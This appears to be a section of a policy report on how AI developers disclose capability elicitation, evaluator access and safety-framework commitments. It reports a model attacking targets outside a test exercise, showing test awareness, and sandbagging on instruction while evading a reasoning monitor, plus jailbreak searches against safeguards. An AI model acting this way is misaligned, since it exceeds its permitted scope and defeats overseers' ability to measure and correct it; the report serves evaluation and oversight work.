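The International Network acknowledges that evaluators with few resources may have to prioritise, but it doesn't say what they should record first. One sensible approach is to start with what nobody can reconstruct later. This includes how long someone spent reading transcripts, why they abandoned a promising tool, and what they said over the phone to a colleague who was typing prompts. People have to write these things down as they happen, whereas software can usually recover the settings, token counts and scores from the logs.

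## What do published evaluations disclose, and what do the rules require?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a good case study of current practice because it accompanies the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Critical is the level above "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, which covers the ability to do AI research.

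OpenAI reports that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It warns that the results are a lower bound, since further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or another scaffold might bring out more capability. Both statements would be true of almost any evaluation, so readers have to look for details in the accounts of individual tests. The table shows which details the card gives. The last four rows cover OpenAI's summaries of outside evaluators' work, and the evaluators' own reports may contain more.

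| Tests of GPT-6 Astra | Elicitation hours | Iterations | Separate tuning tasks | Token limit | Help during runs | Length of outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology tests | No | No | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's automated cyber tests | No | No | No | One test had a cap, but the text omits its value | No | Not applicable |
| OpenAI's expert-led cyber tests | No | No | No | No, but running times given | Yes | Not applicable |
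| OpenAI's AI research tests | No | No | No | No, but time limit given for one test | Partly: one test lets the model see its score up to three times | Not applicable |
| SecureBio (biology) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Irregular (cyber) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| UK AISI (alignment and monitoring) | No | No | No | No | Partly: automated messages in one test | Only "limited" |
| Apollo Research (deception and sabotage) | No | No | No | No | No | Three days |

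No row gives hours, iterations or a split between tuning and test tasks. OpenAI guards against contamination, where the answers to test tasks appear in a model's training data. For example, it built a set of hacking tasks from security flaws that became public only after the model's training data ended. This prevents the model from reproducing memorized answers, but doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff refined the prompt or scaffold on the tasks they later scored.

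The card discloses more about repeated attempts. In a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports the total tokens used across all four attempts.

### The clearest disclosure

The card describes elicitation best when it covers human help during runs. Security experts supervised the model while it searched for unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They were there for safety and to check the results. OpenAI states that they were "not allowed to give the model any expert knowledge or ideas", and they couldn't influence the direction of its research. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary security research, in which a person suggests where to look and keeps the agent from following dead ends.

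The card also discloses that the model had the Codex scaffold at a high reasoning setting, web access, up to 64 subagents, the targets' source code and some common research tools. GPT-6 Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. The kernel attack also took up to 12 hours.

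These details are enough to classify the runs as essentially unaided, although people corrected the choice of target partway through. That matches the threshold's wording on human involvement, because a model can reach Critical by developing working attacks on many well-protected systems "without human intervention". But readers can't tell how reliable the model is, because OpenAI doesn't state how many runs failed or what they cost.

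The missing information also makes it hard to reconcile OpenAI's results with those of the security company Irregular. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular may use a stricter definition of "hardened", or OpenAI may have elicited more capability with its 64 subagents and long runs. Irregular's token budgets and elicitation hours would help decide between these explanations, but the card doesn't include them.

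### When the model falls short of a threshold

These gaps matter more for the conclusion that GPT-6 Astra is below Critical in biology than for its Critical rating in cybersecurity, which more elicitation could only have strengthened. The biology conclusion depends on the model's failure to reach OpenAI's provisional thresholds on four tests.

The model came closest to the threshold on a test that asks it to rank variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy by how well they package their contents. It scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking and the threshold is 0.600. OpenAI reports that the model had 5,000 labelled examples, a programming environment and web search, but not how many prompts or tools its staff tried. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, so the newer model made no progress. The examples may not contain enough information for a better prediction, or both models may have lacked a method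 or tool that a specialist would have provided. An account of the elicitation would help readers judge how likely the second explanation is.

The biology tests also measure the model alone, whereas the Critical threshold includes helping an expert develop a new kind of threat. An expert might improve the model's results by suggesting a method or rejecting an implausible prediction. OpenAI describes the tests as proxies and used a version of the model without refusal training to avoid underestimating the risk. But it reports no result on these tests for an expert working with the model.

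A similar weakness affects the finding that the model is below High in AI self-improvement. In one test, the model has to improve a small language model using a single processor, and OpenAI reduced the time limit from ten hours to five. The shorter limit is fine for comparing models, but a model that fails in five hours might have succeeded in ten.

OpenAI does measure refusal, one source of under-elicitation. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions (63.3%) about practical laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes, the score rose to 54 of 60 (90%). SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, excludes refused questions from its scores, which would give 38 of 44 (86%) here. Both adjusted scores are above the 80% threshold and the raw score is well below it, so reporting only the raw score would have been misleading.

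OpenAI is also more open about the effort it spent attacking its own safeguards. It estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 processor. That excludes the computation used by the attacking models. Publishing a similar figure for capability elicitation would be just as safe.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

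Published evaluations can get even a simple detail such as a token limit wrong. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, and six days later corrected "a 1M token limit" in one section to "an unlimited token budget". The correction changes how a reader should interpret a failure, because a model limited to a million tokens may have failed by running out, which an unlimited budget rules out. This matters most on long tasks, such as UK AISI's simulated 32-step attack.

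Elicitation details missing from a model card may be published in another document. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers readers to its August risk report, published with redactions, for more on how recent incidents in cyber evaluations have increased its uncertainty. On its *Model cards* page, Google DeepMind describes its cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon updated on 13 October 2026, as "simple, structured overviews". It directs readers to separate safety reports for full evaluation results.

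### How access limits outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check a developer's elicitation only if they have enough time and access to do their own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning for only two of those days. The reasoning often included remarks that the model might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had so little time and the model showed so much awareness of testing. Apollo also had to compare the model with GPT-5.5, because it had never had access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol.

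UK AISI had similar problems. According to OpenAI, it couldn't complete its tests of how easily people could monitor GPT-6 Astra during long tasks. Up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber runs. UK AISI did complete a simulation of difficult hacking challenges. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The effect of this change in wording is a good reason to publish the wording or at least describe it.

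Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make access easier to describe, with each level including everything in the one before. They match each level to one of three standards that the EU Code uses to define "appropriate" access.

| Level | Access to the model | Main information about it | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query the model and versions without refusal training, read its reasoning, switch safety filters off | System prompt, available tools, brief statements about the developer's own results | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
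| AL2 | Fine-tune on the evaluator's data, change how the model samples its answers, see the probabilities of output tokens | Sampling settings, detailed methods of the developer's own evaluations | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal states, fine-tune in any way | Full internal reports and transcripts, design of the scaffold | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

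On these definitions, Apollo had some of the model access in AL1 but only 15% of the minimum time. SecureBio could test GPT-6 Astra without refusal training and with the safety filters off, which is also AL1 access. Of the outside testers OpenAI describes in its account of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, four private companies looking for jailbreaks had the deepest access. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which Charnock and colleagues class as AL2 access.

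Deeper access can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. An evaluator who can see only the answers might ask ten times and get an estimate with a standard error of 14 percentage points. With access to token probabilities, the evaluator can read the 30% directly after one query. This works best for short answers that the model gives without reasoning first. On a long hacking task, many sequences of actions could succeed, so the evaluator still has to run the model repeatedly.

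Access to token probabilities or good information about the model can therefore make up for some lack of time. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the parts of access are fully interchangeable, because a hidden behaviour may be nearly impossible to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who knows everything about its training data. Their levels are less clear about time, since they describe AL1 evaluators as lacking the time to design or repeat tests, yet set the same 20-day minimum for AL1 and AL2.

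A developer that won't share its own results can still say whether they agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance. This kind of statement can reveal a serious disagreement without exposing sensitive details, but METR would have to trust OpenAI's judgement of what counts as a disagreement.

### What the developers' frameworks promise

Many companies have published frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks, and a framework's wording affects what kind of elicitation an evaluator needs. For example, OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability requires tests without human help. Its High threshold in biology concerns meaningful assistance to novices, so tests of the model alone can't show whether a model has reached it.

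Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to identifying dangerous capability levels and having protocols to detect, throughout a model's life, when the model reaches them. Those protocols depend on elicitation, because a model that has reached a dangerous level may still fail a poorly designed test. As an earlier section described, Google DeepMind's researchers aim to match the effort of "a motivated bad actor". The company promises to involve external parties in scrutiny "where required or appropriate", so it decides when to involve them unless a law requires it.

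*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

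One policy scored 75% on whether elicitation matches that of threat actors, more than twice the highest overall score of any company. Promising adequate elicitation therefore seems easier than meeting many of the other criteria. The researchers warn that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that companies' practices may differ from their written policies. A company could score highly for its promise about elicitation even if it gave its evaluators only a week to test a model.

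Every company in the study also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without that definition, a developer can't explain why a month of elicitation is enough, because the answer depends on how small the chance of missing a dangerous capability has to be. Many frameworks in the study also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

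Companies could promise more than they have so far. The researchers calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The scores are somewhat out of date because Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026.

### The EU Code and California's law

The European Union goes further than the companies' own frameworks by setting expectations for elicitation itself. The EU AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is not itself a law, but signatories must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

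Charnock and colleagues describe the parts of the Code's Appendix 3 that affect elicitation:

- Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation. Developers should minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of undetected sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute's summary adds that elicitation should match what potential misusers could achieve.
- Appendix 3.3 covers safeguards. Evaluators have to assess whether they work as planned and whether people can get round them, including under deliberate attack.
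- Appendix 3.4 covers resources. Evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where these are appropriate to the risk and the method. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

The 20 business days are the only firm number in this account, and they apply only to "most" cases. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra therefore don't prove a breach, especially since other evaluators may have had longer. The other requirements depend on what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 the minimum under the Code but acknowledge that the text is open to interpretation. They also note that using best-practice or state-of-the-art methods isn't necessarily enough to comply.

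The requirement on sandbagging may be the hardest to meet. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra sandbagging covertly.

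The experiment shows that the model can sandbag on request, but isn't evidence that it does so unprompted. It still weakens any safety case that assumes models are very unlikely to be able to sandbag, which was a reasonable assumption in 2024. More hours of prompting may not solve this problem, because a model hiding an ability could fail every new prompt too. Fine-tuning and access to the model's internal states are more promising, but outside evaluators get these only at AL2 and AL3.

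California's SB 53 affects evaluation methods less directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that the law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including the risk from models they use internally. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. A specific promise about elicitation could therefore become enforceable, although the paper notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a broken promise of 20 days' testing is easier to prove than a broken promise of "appropriate" testing.

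### Reasons for saying little

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information about elicitation, and security is the most important. OpenAI didn't name the browser or operating system that GPT-6 Astra attacked, or explain how the attacks worked, because some systems may remain unpatched. It also shares its detailed biological threat scenarios only with selected third parties.

Giving evaluators deeper access creates further risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who sees token probabilities may be able to work out details of the model's architecture. A leak of an evaluator's fine-tuning data or methods for bypassing safeguards could help attackers. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally pass on trade secrets.

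Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries. Evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model's weights on the developer's servers, using accounts that expire automatically. Developers can also log what evaluators do and require non-disclosure agreements. This seems plausible for AL2, since companies have already offered parts of it. It is less certain for AL3, because no outside evaluator has tried that depth of access on a closed model.

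Giving evaluators access also takes staff time and can delay a release. Someone at the company has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often while colleagues are preparing the release. The developer may keep changing the model during the twenty business days, so the results may not apply to the version it releases. It could reduce this problem by giving evaluators an early version for building their tests and a nearly final one for the scored runs, but it would still have to wait for the results if they were to influence the release.

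None of these reasons does much to justify omitting the hours spent on elicitation, the number of iterations or the length of outside access. These figures take little effort to record and reveal little sensitive information. Developers can also publish them after a model's release. OpenAI updated the GPT-6 Astra card three times in the month after publication, including a correction to health scores from a misconfigured test. It could add these figures in the same way, although outsiders would get them too late to question the release before it happened.
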